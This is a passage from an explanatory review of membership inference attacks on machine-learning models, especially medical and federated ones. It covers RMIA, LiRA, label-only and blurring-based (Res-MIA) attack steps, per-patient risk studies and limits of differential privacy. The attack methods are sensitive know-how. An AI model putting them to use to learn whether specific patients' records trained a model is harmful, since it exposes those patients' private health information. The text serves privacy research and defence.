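where $\gamma$ is a chosen number no smaller than 1. Suppose the target gives Maria's outcome a probability of 0.96 and the reference average is 0.80, so her ratio is 1.2. If $\gamma$ is 1 and 980 of 1,000 comparison patients have a ratio of 1.2 or less, her score is 0.98. Calling everyone with at least this score a member should produce about 2% false positives.

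The reference models account for some outcomes being easier to predict than others, and the comparison records show whether a ratio of 1.2 is unusual. If the target is more confident than the reference models about everyone, many non-members will have ratios that high. Ideally, half of the reference models are trained on Maria's record. A version that takes less computation uses only models trained without it and adjusts their average upwards.

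With a single reference model, RMIA reached an AUC of 0.87 on CIFAR-100 and 0.69 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.69 and 0.53 for offline LiRA. With 254 reference models, half of them trained on the target record, the two attacks had nearly the same AUC. At a strict threshold of one false positive per 10,000 non-members on CIFAR-10, RMIA identified 1.2% of members with one reference model and 2.9% with four.

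### Seeing only the label, or holding the weights

Some operators return only the predicted category. An attacker can still call every correctly predicted record a member, as in Yeom and colleagues' example, but a good model also predicts most non-members correctly. A better method is to submit many slightly altered copies of Maria's record and count how often the prediction stays correct. Training tends to move the boundary between categories away from the training records, so it often takes a larger change to alter the prediction for a member. This method requires many queries, which an operator may notice or limit. According to Carlini and colleagues, label-only attacks can match the accuracy of shadow-model attacks on an even mix of members and non-members, but it was an open question whether label-only attacks work at low false-positive rates.

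An attacker who holds the weights can also see, among other things, the network's internal activity and how further training on Maria's record would change each weight. Yet Jebreel and colleagues conclude from earlier research that such white-box attacks gain little over black-box ones, because the loss on a record is the strongest single sign of membership. An attacker who sees only the model's probabilities can already calculate that loss. Carlini and colleagues left open whether the extra information helps more at low false-positive rates.

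Besides allowing unlimited queries, the weights give the attacker exact probabilities even if the public version of the model shows only labels. They also reveal the model's architecture, which helps in building reference models, though this advantage may be small. When Carlini and colleagues attacked one type of network using reference models of a different but similar type, the share of members identified fell only from 5% to 4%.

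### When an attack detects the source instead

Suppose researchers test an attack on the chemotherapy model using members from the ten hospitals and non-members from a hospital abroad. If that hospital measures blood markers differently, the attack might separate the two groups perfectly without detecting any effect of training on individual patients. The same can happen if the non-members are more recent patients who received newer drugs.

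This is the main objection to much of the published evidence on large language models. Developers often don't disclose their training data, so researchers have had to collect members and non-members afterwards, often by choosing texts from before and after the model's training. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested eight such datasets with simple classifiers that never used the model. These classifiers beat the best published attack on all eight.

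The WikiMIA dataset draws its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. At a 5% false positive rate, the best published attack identified 43% of members. A search for dates in the text identified 52%, and a classifier based on which words appeared identified 95%. Matching the dates closely did not fully solve the problem. Scientific papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain terms such as "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that March.

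A blind classifier's success means that these tests cannot distinguish leakage from differences in the texts, so the models may still leak. This problem does not affect experiments that randomly divide one dataset into members and non-members, as Carlini and colleagues and Zarifzadeh and colleagues did for their main results.

Researchers have responded partly by building better tests, though many weak ones are still in use. *FiMMIA* (2025) checked several recent text and image datasets and found severe differences between members and non-members in most of them. It treats a blind classifier's score as the minimum a real attack must beat.

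In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 membership inference attacks on OLMo 2, a family of language models whose training data are public. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on quality and date, and removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data. A blind classifier then did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.50, while the best attack averaged 0.68. When they deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUC of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42, far more than the 0.18 by which the best attack had beaten guessing.

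### Strong attacks on language models

Most of these 18 attacks use no reference models, so a stronger attack might do better. To test this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models. Their models had 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and each was trained on a random half of a collection of web text, so members and non-members came from the same source. The researchers chose LiRA over RMIA because LiRA worked better in this setting.

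After one pass over an amount of text typical for the size of the model, LiRA's AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, above the 0.5 expected from guessing. But even among the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 287 were not. Repeated passes made the attack stronger, raising the AUC for one model from 0.57 after the first pass to 0.80 after the tenth. A hospital that takes part in every round also trains on its records many times, so the results for a single pass may understate the risk to its patients.

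Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closer to a direct measurement. They repeated the final 50-billion-token training stage of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with the original data in the original order, but replaced a small part of the data with new documents. The new documents came from 7,814 pairs, nearly all real texts, matched for source, length and difficulty. A coin flip decided which document in each pair went into the training data. The original model, which had trained on neither document in any pair, was an almost ideal reference model.

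For documents that were new to the model and that it trained on once, the attack had an AUC of 0.77 but identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. At that rate, if one in 500 candidate documents were a member, more than 99% of the documents flagged would be non-members. Attacks without a reference model reached an AUC of at most 0.57, lower than Shi and colleagues' 0.68. One possible reason is that Shi and colleagues did not match their texts for difficulty.

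Documents were much easier to detect when the training data contained more copies of them. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack identified 6% of scientific papers included once, 14% of those included twice, 41% of those included four times and 79% of those included eight times. The last three figures are rough because each comes from about 100 pairs. After further training to turn the model into an assistant, 89% of the average effect of including a document remained.

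Evidence also adds up across documents. With the near-ideal reference model, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect, four times out of five, that the model had trained on one side of the pairs. This requires comparison documents that really match, but it suggests that a phone user who contributed many messages could be easier to detect than any one of the messages.

The experiment also showed a subtler version of the source problem, in which scientific papers left out of training became more predictable because the model had trained on similar ones. This shift was nearly twice as large as the effect of including a particular paper. Similarly, a model trained at Maria's hospital may fit all of that hospital's patients better, including those whose records it never used. An attacker who compares it with a model from elsewhere could mistake these non-members for members.

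### What a former client has

A hospital that helped train the chemotherapy model has its weights, and records from a similar source. It also knows the training procedure, so it can build reference models that closely resemble the final one.

The attacking hospital's records need not include any of its partners' patients. Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA worked just as well when the reference models and the target shared no training records, as long as the records came from the same population. When they came from a different source, the attack identified fewer members at low false-positive rates. A hospital should therefore be better at attacking partners whose patients resemble its own than at attacking, for example, a children's hospital.

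Banaei and colleagues found that an attack works better with a reference model that closely resembles the target. Without a reference, a simple attack based on the loss had an AUC of 0.52. Using a copy of the model from before the final training stage as the reference raised the AUC to 0.60, and using a model trained on the original data in a different order raised it to 0.75. A former client's best reference is probably somewhere between these two. The client may have kept earlier versions of the shared model, but if Maria's hospital took part from the start, those versions had already been trained on her record. The client can also train new models, but not on its partners' data.

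The hospital can set the threshold using records of its own patients that were left out of training. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, setting a separate threshold for each document type, using non-members of that type, raised the share of members identified at 1% false positives from 3.8% to 16.5%. Most of the gain came from short question-and-answer posts, and an attacker would first have to know each document's type.

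A client also knows its own records, which are part of the training set. This can matter because a record's exposure depends on what else is in the data. In *Lost in the Averages* (2024), Guépin, Krco and colleagues studied a program that generates synthetic records from 1,000 real ones. When they averaged the risk over many random datasets, 94% of the records at high risk in the actual dataset appeared to be at low risk. In another test, they gave the attacker every training record except the one in question, and the average AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.79. No client knows that much, but in a federation of two hospitals, the larger one may hold most of the training records.

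Finally, a former client often has a better prior because it knows which hospitals took part, over what period, and which patients were eligible. If a partner contributed half of its eligible patients and Maria was eligible, the former client starts with a 50% probability that her record was in the training data, rather than 1%. A likelihood ratio of 20 then raises that probability to about 95%.

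## Retraining experiments that measure the risk to individual patients

Maria's likelihood ratio of 20 came from invented scores. To measure the privacy risk to real patients, researchers have to train a model many times with and without each patient's records and compare the results. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, did this for seven clinical datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of mammograms, skin photographs, retinal images, electrocardiograms and emergency-department records. The smallest dataset has 16,523 images and the largest 418,007 records from about 201,000 patients.

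### A score for each patient

For each dataset, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 small neural networks, each on a random half of the patients, so every patient's records were in the training data of 100 models and absent from the other 100. *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* used a smaller version of this design in 2018, with 100 models.

The researchers then recorded how confident each model was in the correct answer for a given record, using the same scale as LiRA. Let $m_1$ and $s_1$ be the mean and standard deviation for the models trained with the record, and $m_0$ and $s_0$ those for the models trained without it. Knolle and colleagues calculated the record's AUC as

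$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\left(\frac{m_1-m_0}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_0^2}}\right)$$

This calculation gave Maria's record an AUC of 0.92. A patient's score is the highest AUC among that patient's records, because recognising one record is enough to show that the patient took part.

Each random half has to include either all of a patient's records or none of them. Otherwise a model trained without one of Maria's X-rays might have trained on another that looks almost the same, and the missing X-ray would seem to have little effect. When the researchers split the data by record in early trials, they underestimated the risk to patients with several similar records.

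Taking the highest of several estimates inflates the score slightly. With 100 models in each group, the estimate for an unexposed record has a standard error of about 0.04. A patient with 20 unexposed mammograms would therefore score about 0.58 on average if the errors were independent, well short of the 0.95 that Knolle and colleagues call near-perfect attack success. However, an attacker could combine evidence from all of a patient's records instead of relying on the most revealing one. *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models* (2021) found more leakage when attacks averaged over each patient's records than when they used single records.

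### Why the average hides the most exposed patients

In all seven datasets, a small group of patients was highly exposed, although the usual AUC for the whole dataset stayed close to 0.5. Suppose 1% of patients score 0.98 and the rest score 0.50. The mean is

$$0.01\times 0.98+0.99\times 0.50\approx 0.505$$

A developer who saw only this number would probably conclude that the attack had failed. The usual test ranks all the records together instead of averaging individual scores, but the unexposed records, which are the majority, dilute the result in much the same way.

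The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate can still hide the risk to an individual, because it is averaged over all members. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) gives the extreme example of a program that reveals whether one particular person is in the data and nothing about anyone else. If the data contain 10,000 people, that person is 0.01% of the members, so the leak barely changes the measured rate. Adding more people makes the program look safer, although it still exposes that person.

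Aerni and colleagues found a similar gap in real models. They used 20,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their attack identified 4% of members overall but identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land. Feldman and Zhang had found that models memorise these kinds of image most.

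### How far to trust a high score

Retraining on halves of one dataset can exaggerate the risk. Any two halves share many patients, so the 200 models resemble one another more than if each had trained on a fresh sample. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this similarity makes the standard deviations too small and the AUC too high. The paper's simplest correction multiplies the number inside $\Phi$ by $\sqrt{1-N/N_+}$, where $N$ is the number of records used to train each model and $N_+$ is the number in the whole pool. For halves, this factor is about 0.71, which lowers a measured AUC of 0.95 to 0.88. Only a measured AUC of 0.99 or more stays above 0.95.

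With this correction, fewer of the patients in Knolle and colleagues' study would count as near-perfect targets, though those with the highest scores would still be badly exposed. The correction can overcorrect, because some of the variation between models comes from randomness in training rather than from the choice of patients. In one of Jälkö and colleagues' experiments, on a table of personal data, it tended to make the average AUC too low.

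The right correction also depends on what the attacker knows. The correction estimates the risk from an outsider, who does not know who else was in the training data. A hospital that supplied half of the records knows much more, so the uncorrected score may be closer to the actual risk from that hospital. Even that score averages over many random halves, which Guépin and colleagues found can hide a high risk in the actual dataset.

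A moderate score does not prove that a record is safe either. If an attacker could identify a record with certainty in 5% of training runs and do no better than chance in the rest, its AUC would be only about 0.525.

### Larger models expose more patients

Knolle and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger models on two of the datasets. For the skin photographs, the share of images with an AUC of at least 0.95 rose steeply:

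| Model | Image size in pixels | Share at 0.95 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 64 × 64 | None |
| Larger convolutional network | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Vision transformer of the same design | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 |

In a dataset of this size, 1 in 10,000 is one or two images and 1 in 10 is more than 1,600. The dataset has no patient identifiers, so the researchers treated every image as a separate patient. This probably understates the risk to any patient who contributed several similar photographs.

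The table does not isolate the effect of model size. The last step, a hundredfold increase, came from giving the same kind of transformer larger images. That model had also been pre-trained on more than 14 million ordinary photographs before training on images of skin conditions. Pre-training alone seems unlikely to explain the increase, since Jebreel and colleagues found that it reduced leakage on CIFAR-10, but the experiment cannot rule it out.

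The larger models were also much better at classifying the skin conditions. This fits Feldman's argument that the best accuracy on varied data requires memorising unusual records. But on one of the chest X-ray datasets, the transformers exposed more patients than the convolutional networks and were less accurate. The researchers recommend that developers check whether they need a larger model's extra performance before accepting the extra risk.

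Most of the study's other results come from networks with about 1.5 million parameters and images of 64 × 64 pixels, chosen to save computing time. Hospitals that use larger models and higher-resolution images may expose more of their patients.

### Which groups are most exposed

The researchers also compared the 1% of records with the highest AUC in each dataset, which were the most exposed, with the dataset as a whole. In the emergency-department data, records from patients insured through Medicaid, the US public scheme for people on low incomes, were 126% more common in this top 1% than in the whole dataset. This means that about 2.3% of Medicaid patients' records were in the top 1%. Records from Black patients were 31% more common in the top 1% than in the whole dataset, and those from cancer patients were 18% more common.

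The differences were larger for mammograms. Images with findings suspicious of cancer were 1,179% more common in the most exposed 1%, so nearly 13% of them fell in that group. Images of extremely dense breasts were 755% more common. The models were trained to predict breast density, and their training labels did not identify suspicious findings. A model can therefore memorise a patient because of a feature unrelated to its task.

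Small groups tended to be over-represented, but the correlation between group size and exposure was only weak to moderate, and some comparisons showed no significant difference. Group membership can also be a proxy for other factors, and Knolle and colleagues caution that differences in breast density probably distort the racial comparison in the mammography data. Their statistical test also counts records rather than patients. The mammography patients averaged about 19 images each, so a fairly small number of women could account for many of the most exposed images.

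The top 1% is a relative category, so in a dataset where few records are at serious risk, many records in the top 1% may have only moderate scores. The percentages show how unevenly the risk is distributed, but not how many people in each group an attacker could identify.

### Attacks with fewer resources

An attacker can use far fewer than 200 models. Knolle and colleagues attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models using RMIA and one reference model. They downloaded the reference model already trained, so the attack needed no training and would run on an ordinary computer. The attack's AUC was 0.61 against a model trained on CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford Hospital, and 0.65 against one trained on MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a hospital in Boston.

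These two figures show that the attack is practical, but they are weak evidence of how much the models leak. The researchers used 25,000 images from each dataset and took each model's non-members from the other model's hospital, so the attack may partly have detected which hospital an image came from. Both tests used the same images with the roles reversed, so the results can't be explained by one hospital's X-rays being easier to read. However, each model may still fit its own hospital's patients better, even those it wasn't trained on. The researchers acknowledge that the figures are not comparable with those from a random split, and argue that a real attacker would face the same kind of difference between members and non-members.

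They also tested attackers who had only part of a record. In one test on the emergency-department data, the attacker knew 20 of the 64 features, including the patient's age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. In another, the attacker had one of the 12 signals in an electrocardiogram. The attacks generally became weaker, but some patients still had high scores. This matters for someone like Maria, because an attacker can get basic facts much more easily than a full hospital record.

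### Protecting a record without protecting the patient

Training with differential privacy lowered the patients' scores, and smaller values of epsilon lowered them further. Knolle and colleagues applied the guarantee to single records. In most of their tests, no patient's score exceeded the limit the guarantee implies, but some patients' scores exceeded it at the strongest setting, an epsilon of 1.

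This is consistent with the mathematics, because the limit covers one record and many patients had several. In the simplest form of differential privacy, the highest possible AUC is $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, or 0.73 when epsilon is 1. For a patient with three records, the guarantee weakens to an epsilon of 3, and the highest possible AUC rises to 0.95. The researchers used a slightly different form of the guarantee, but it has the same problem. They conclude that full protection has to cover all of a patient's records together. Knolle notes in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* that few hospitals use differential privacy of any kind.

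### When a patient comes back

Memorisation can affect patients even if nobody attacks the model. Germany's breast-screening programme, for example, uses a model trained on mammograms from the population it serves, so many women will return to a model that may have trained on their earlier images. In September 2026, the same group (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, *Memorisation bias in medical AI*) studied the effect on such patients using four large datasets of electrocardiograms, chest X-rays and emergency-department records. They divided patients' records into earlier and later ones, then trained 200 models, each on the earlier records of a random half of the patients. For each later record, they compared the predictions of the 100 models that had trained on that patient's earlier records with those of the 100 that had not.

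In every dataset, some predictions differed significantly between the two groups of models. When the researchers divided the models at random instead, they found no significant differences. Most changes were small, but a few exceeded 70 percentage points. In the largest dataset, with electrocardiograms from 1.8 million patients, the effect sometimes appeared in records made more than 25 years after the patient's last training record, though it became rarer and weaker with time.

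The researchers compared three types of model on the emergency-department data. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, while logistic regression gives each feature a single weight. Diagnostic AUC in the table measures how well the model predicts outcomes for new patients, not how well an attack succeeds.

| Model | Diagnostic AUC | Training records with changed predictions | Later records with changed predictions | Largest change on a later record |
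|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.834 | 93.5% | 2.25% | 16.7 points |
| Neural network | 0.834 | 3.6% | 0.12% | 10.2 points |
| Logistic regression | 0.825 | 0.8% | 0.04% | 1.2 points |

The random forest was no more accurate than the neural network, yet its predictions changed for about 18 times as many later records. This result suggests that switching to a different type of model can sometimes greatly reduce memorisation without reducing accuracy, although Feldman and Zhang found that different neural networks memorise largely the same images. The percentages include all statistically detectable changes, however small, so they do not mean that an attacker could identify 93.5% of the patients.

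Training on a patient's records tended to pull later predictions towards that patient's earlier state of health. Suppose Maria contributed several normal electrocardiograms and later has a heart attack. A model trained on the normal ones may give the heart attack a lower probability than a similar model trained without them. Models trained on patients' earlier records detected significantly fewer cases when those patients returned with a new condition, but if a patient's health had not changed, the models were more accurate than they would have been for someone whose records were not used in training. A trial that tests a model mainly on returning patients with unchanged health could therefore overestimate its accuracy.

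The number of missed diagnoses was modest. The researchers divided the records so that the later ones contained more new conditions than usual, and they compared diagnoses only for records whose predictions had changed detectably. They also simulated the models' use without including doctors, who might have caught the errors. The study shows that the effect exists and in which direction, but not how often it would harm patients in practice.

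Differential privacy for single records reduced these changes, but many remained even at an epsilon of 1. When the guarantee covered whole patients, the researchers found at most two affected later records in one electrocardiogram dataset and none in the other, across epsilon values from 1 to 1,000. To provide this guarantee, they kept only each patient's most recent training record, which removed about 70% of the training data and reduced the models' accuracy.

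### Do the results apply to federated models?

Knolle and colleagues write in the first study that federated learning provides no protection against these attacks, because the attacks target the finished model. But in both studies they trained all their models on pooled data.

Their argument is right that the attack needs access only to the final model. If federated and pooled training produced the same model, the attack would work equally well on both. In practice the two methods usually produce different models, and the argument does not show that a federated model memorises the same patients as a pooled model, or memorises them as strongly.

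Evidence from federated training is inconclusive. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) measured slightly more memorisation in a federated version of the language model Llama 2 7B than in a version trained on pooled data. One suggested reason is that each client can use its own learning rate, which lets it fit the model more closely to its own data. *FinP* (2025) similarly argues that clients with unusual data are prone to overfit during local training, though it focuses on attacks by the server. Averaging over many clients counteracts this because it slows the fitting of a record that only one client holds.

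The uneven risk between patients is the finding most likely to carry over to federated training. A patient with a rare combination of features is still rare when the data stay in separate hospitals, and the model still has few similar patients to learn from. The size of the gap between groups is harder to predict. *Mitigating Membership Inference Vulnerability in Personalized Federated Learning* (2025) found that minority groups with little training data were more exposed, but it studied a method that trains a separate model for each cluster of similar clients. In a single shared model, the result may depend on whether a small group is concentrated at one hospital or spread over all ten.

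Some of the later study's results may also apply to federated models. *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) found that attackers could often tell whether a person's data had helped train a federated model, even without the exact records. This suggests that federated models can respond differently to new data from a person whose data they were trained on, but it does not show that they would miss diagnoses. The figures for random forests do not apply to federated averaging, because separately trained forests have no matching weights to average.

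Returning patients might be easier to protect in a federation than with pooled, anonymised data, where nobody can easily tell which patients contributed. A hospital in a federation still holds its own training records, so if it keeps a list of the patients it included, it can avoid using the model on them or warn their doctors. The list would not help if a patient later went to a different hospital.

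Researchers could measure the difference directly by repeating the experiment with the same patients and the same type of model, training 200 models by federated averaging and 200 on pooled data. Each federated model would use a random half of the patients at every hospital, and its pooled counterpart would use the same patients. The two sets of models would need similar accuracy, since a less accurate federated model might leak less because it had learned less. Comparing each patient's risk scores under the two methods would show whether federation lowers the risk for the most exposed patients or only for the average one. Repeating the test with different numbers of clients, rounds and local steps would show which of these affect the risk.

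Suitable data already exist: the mammograms in the first study came from four hospital sites and could form a small federation, as could the two chest X-ray datasets, which use the same 14 labels. The computation should also be manageable, because researchers can simulate a federation on one computer, and Knolle and colleagues estimate that repeating all the experiments in their first study would take about 900 hours on a single graphics processor. The hardest part in a real federation would be handling patients who attended more than one hospital. Unless the researchers include or exclude all of Maria's records together, some of the models supposedly trained without her will have learned from her records at another hospital, and her risk will look lower than it is.

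## Membership tests on federated models, including the NIST red-team event

Researchers have also attacked models they trained by federated averaging. The results depend heavily on what the attacker could see. A clinic or a former client has the final model, but in much of the federated literature the attacker is a server that sees each client's separate model, or someone who follows every round of training. These attackers have more information, so their success rates are a poor guide to what someone could learn from the final model alone.

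### What the extra views are worth

*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) is an early study of membership inference in federated learning. It compared two attackers in federations of four clients: the server, which saw each client's weights in five of the rounds, and a participating client, which saw only the averaged weights from more than one round. Both attackers knew the membership of thousands of records and used these to train an attack classifier. Its main input was the gradient, which shows how each weight would change if the model took one more training step on the target record. These changes are smaller for members because the model has already trained on those records.

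The table shows the share of correct answers on an equal mix of members and non-members. The attacker in the last column had one fully trained model and no earlier versions of it.

| Data and network | Server, federated | Participant, federated | One model, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 85.1% | 73.1% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 79.2% | 72.2% | 74.3% |
| Texas hospital discharges | 66.4% | 62.4% | 68.3% |
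| Shopping records | 72.4% | 65.8% | 73.4% |

The participant always did worse than the server, because averaging mixes the target's contribution with everyone else's. It also did worse than the attacker with the pooled model, but this does not show that averaging protects records, because more data tends to reduce memorisation by itself. In the hospital test, the four clients had 32,000 records between them, compared with 10,000 for the pooled model.

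The server's accuracy on AlexNet was 57.4% with five rounds between the 5th and the 25th, and 85.1% with five between the 100th and the 300th. Most of the leakage therefore seems to build up late in training. An attacker who has only the final model may lose less than expected by missing the earlier rounds, but Nasr and colleagues did not test this attacker on a federated model.

*FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests an attack by a server that sees every client's update in all 300 rounds. The attack compares the target client's update with those of the other nine clients, which show what an update looks like without the target record. On CIFAR-100 with AlexNet, it identified 67% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, while a plain loss attack identified 0.18%.

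This comparison makes the final model look safer than it is. Zhu and colleagues tested whether an image belonged to one particular client, and by their description, about 4,500 of the 5,500 non-members were images that other clients had trained on. The final model was also trained on those images, so an attacker who has only that model has little chance of telling them from the target client's images. If the loss attack queried the shared model, it was bound to do badly.

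Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that secure aggregation blocks the stronger attack. It would also block attacks on each client's own model, such as those in *Privacy and Accuracy Implications of Model Complexity and Integration* (2023), but it does not block an attack on the final model.

### Attacks on the final model alone

A fair test of the final model needs members from all the clients, non-members from the same population, and an attacker who sees only the averaged model. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) describes one such test, in which the attacker knows the training procedure but not which client held which record, and learns to recognize members using a shadow model trained on similar data.

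Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki (2026), in *Res-MIA*, tested an attack that needs no shadow model. It rests on the idea that a model relies on fine detail to recognise images it trained on, but more on coarse shapes and colours to recognise new ones. Blurring an image should therefore reduce the model's confidence more if the image is a member. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker queries the model with the original image, which is 32 pixels wide, and notes the predicted class and its probability, $p_0$.
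2. The attacker halves the resolution by averaging neighbouring pixels, enlarges the result to its original size by repeating pixels, and queries the model again.
3. After five halvings the image has an effective resolution of one pixel. The probability of the original class is now $p_5$.
4. The score is the average fall per step, $(p_0-p_5)/5$, and a higher score suggests a member.

For example, if the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.23, the score is 0.15. If it falls from 0.90 to 0.50, the score is 0.08.

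Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki tested the attack on a network that ten clients had trained on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images each. The network classified about 85% of new images correctly. The test used 1,000 members, 100 from each client, and 1,000 non-members. The attack's AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.75 for a loss attack and 0.68 for an attack based on how evenly the model spreads its probabilities. The AUC for individual clients' images ranged from 0.86 to 0.89, so no client was much safer than the others.

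At a threshold that identified 80% of members, the attack also flagged 19% of non-members. If 1% of the candidates were members, only about 4% of those flagged would be members. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki did not measure the true-positive rate at a strict threshold, so the results do not show whether the attack can identify any member with confidence.

Only the first and last queries affect the score, and the last image should be a plain square in the original's average colour. Enlarging the image by a smoother method should produce nearly the same square, yet it lowered the AUC to 0.72, which is hard to explain. The attack may therefore work differently from its published description, and someone should replicate the AUC of 0.88 before others rely on it. The loss attack does not depend on this detail, and its AUC of 0.75 is enough to show that averaging ten clients' models left a clear membership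 signal in the final model.

### Testing for a person instead of a record

In subject-level inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a model was trained on any of a person's data, without needing the exact records used in training. For example, an insurer may have some of Maria's blood results, but not the ones that the hospitals used, and could still attempt this attack.

*Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* tests subject membership inference on handwritten letters and digits from 3,500 people. Half of the people were members, with each member's images spread about evenly over 16 clients. The clients trained on half of these images, and the attacker received samples from the other half. The attack counts how many of a person's images have a loss below a threshold, which the attacker sets using 100 people whose membership is already known.

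Against the final model, the attack correctly classified about 82% of people. It identified 89% of members, and its precision of 79% implies that it also flagged about 24% of non-members. It did almost as well when the attacker knew the membership of only five people. A second attack, which tracked the loss through every round, did only slightly better. The final model therefore leaks nearly as much about membership as the whole training history, at least to these two simple attacks.

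The attack worked about equally well when the researchers trained a model on the same data pooled in one place. This is one of the few direct comparisons of federated and pooled training on a final model. But the researchers spread each person's images evenly over the clients, which makes federated averaging behave much like pooled training. The result could be different for hospitals with different kinds of patients.

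With pooled data, the attack already worked well after two rounds, before the model had overfitted. The model had probably learned each person's handwriting style as well as particular images. A hospital model might similarly learn something stable about Maria, such as an unusual heart rhythm, and respond to it in recordings it never trained on.

The risk varies greatly with the data. On lines from Shakespeare's plays, with each character treated as a person, the attack did no better than guessing. The model predicted the next letter, and the characters barely differ in how they use letters. The researchers also simulated 720 federations with artificial data. In half of them the attack did no better than guessing, but in others it was nearly perfect. The most exposed federations had records with 1,000 features, people whose records often repeated, networks with at least three hidden layers,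 and at least 20 rounds of training.

Differential privacy reduced the risk in the handwriting test. The next table shows the effect of an epsilon of 4 with different units of privacy.

| Unit of privacy | Attack accuracy | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 82% | 91.9% |
| One record | 73% | 85.1% |
| One person | 65% | 81.5% |
| One client | 51% | 41.0% |

Protecting whole people instead of single records lowered accuracy by a further 3.6 points and gave better protection, though the attack still did better than guessing. Protecting whole clients stopped the attack but made the model nearly useless.

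### Uneven data and federated generative models

Most of these tests divide the data evenly, but real participants, such as a children's hospital and a cancer centre, can have very different patients. Several studies suggest that uneven data increase the risk, though they measure it during training rather than on the fully trained model.

In *The Geometry of Privacy* (2026), Arroyo Galende, Apellániz and colleagues studied a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate new images. Five clients trained it for 20 rounds on tissue images. In each round, the researchers checked whether a client's update was at least a tenth of the size of the combined update, and whether adding it made the model fit that client's own data better. Their risk measure is the share of cases in which both were true.

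With only five clients, every update was large enough, so the result depended on the second condition. When the clients had similar data, the measure started at 1 and fell to 0 by about the middle of training, because the model had already learned the same things from the other clients' updates. But the measure stayed at 1 until the end of training when each client had different types of tissue.

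This measure assumes an attacker who can separate the client's update from the rest, rather than one who has only the finished model. It counts any improvement on the client's data, including general learning about a type of tissue. It shows that a client with unusual data keeps influencing the model until the last round, but not that anyone could identify a particular image afterwards.

Zhu and colleagues also attacked federated image generation, using the server's full view of every round. The clients shared learned prompts for a diffusion model, a common type of image generator. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the researchers identified only 3.0% of members on CIFAR-100 and 4.5% on another image set, far fewer than with most of their classifiers. An attacker with only the finished prompts would probably identify even fewer, although a better attack could identify more.

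Uneven data also made classifiers easier to attack in Zhu and colleagues' tests, but memorisation may not explain all of this. If only one client has pictures of cats, the label "cat" is enough to link a picture to that client. *Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) gives another reason, which is that uneven data make the clients' separate models differ more. Averaging hides these separate models, so neither effect necessarily carries over to the final model.

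In theory, differences between clients' data could make the final model leak either more or less. If a record resembles nothing at the other clients, their data doesn't offset its influence on the model, as in the earlier example with four clients. But averaging very different local models can also produce a model that fits everyone's records less closely, and such a model may reveal less about them.

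### More clients and more local training

The effect of adding clients depends on who is attacking. In Nasr and colleagues' tests on AlexNet, the accuracy of a participant's attack fell from 89.0% with two clients to 67.2% with five. The participant saw only an average, in which each client's share shrank as more clients joined. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the server's attack generally grew stronger as the number of clients rose from 2 to 20. The server saw every update separately, and each new client gave it another one for comparison.

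The participant's view is closer to that of someone with the final model, so a larger federation probably lowers the risk. But Nasr and colleagues' experiment cannot show how much of the fall came from averaging, because each new client also added data.

Arroyo Galende and colleagues give a formula for how much one client's update stands out:

$$\frac{\text{size of the client's update}}{\text{size of the combined update}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2+2r\lambda}}$$

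Here $r$ is the size of the other clients' total contribution relative to this client's, and $\lambda$ measures how closely the two align in direction, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). When $K$ clients send updates of equal size, the ratio is $1/K$ if all the updates point the same way (0.1 for ten clients) and $1/\sqrt{K}$ if they point in unrelated directions (about 0.32 for ten clients). A hospital whose patients differ from everyone else's may therefore get less privacy protection from a large federation than the number of clients suggests.

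Zhu and colleagues varied the number of local passes over each client's data from one to nine per round, and more passes helped the attacker. If the number of rounds stays the same, more local passes also mean more total training, which gives the model more chances to memorise. When Sefidgaran and colleagues kept total training fixed, the gap between training and test performance grew with more frequent averaging. A developer who doubles the local passes but halves the rounds may therefore not increase the leak.

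### The NIST genomics event

In 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, invited the public to attack federated models that it had prepared from genomic data. Most researchers choose their own data and attack their own models. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes the entry that did best overall in membership inference.

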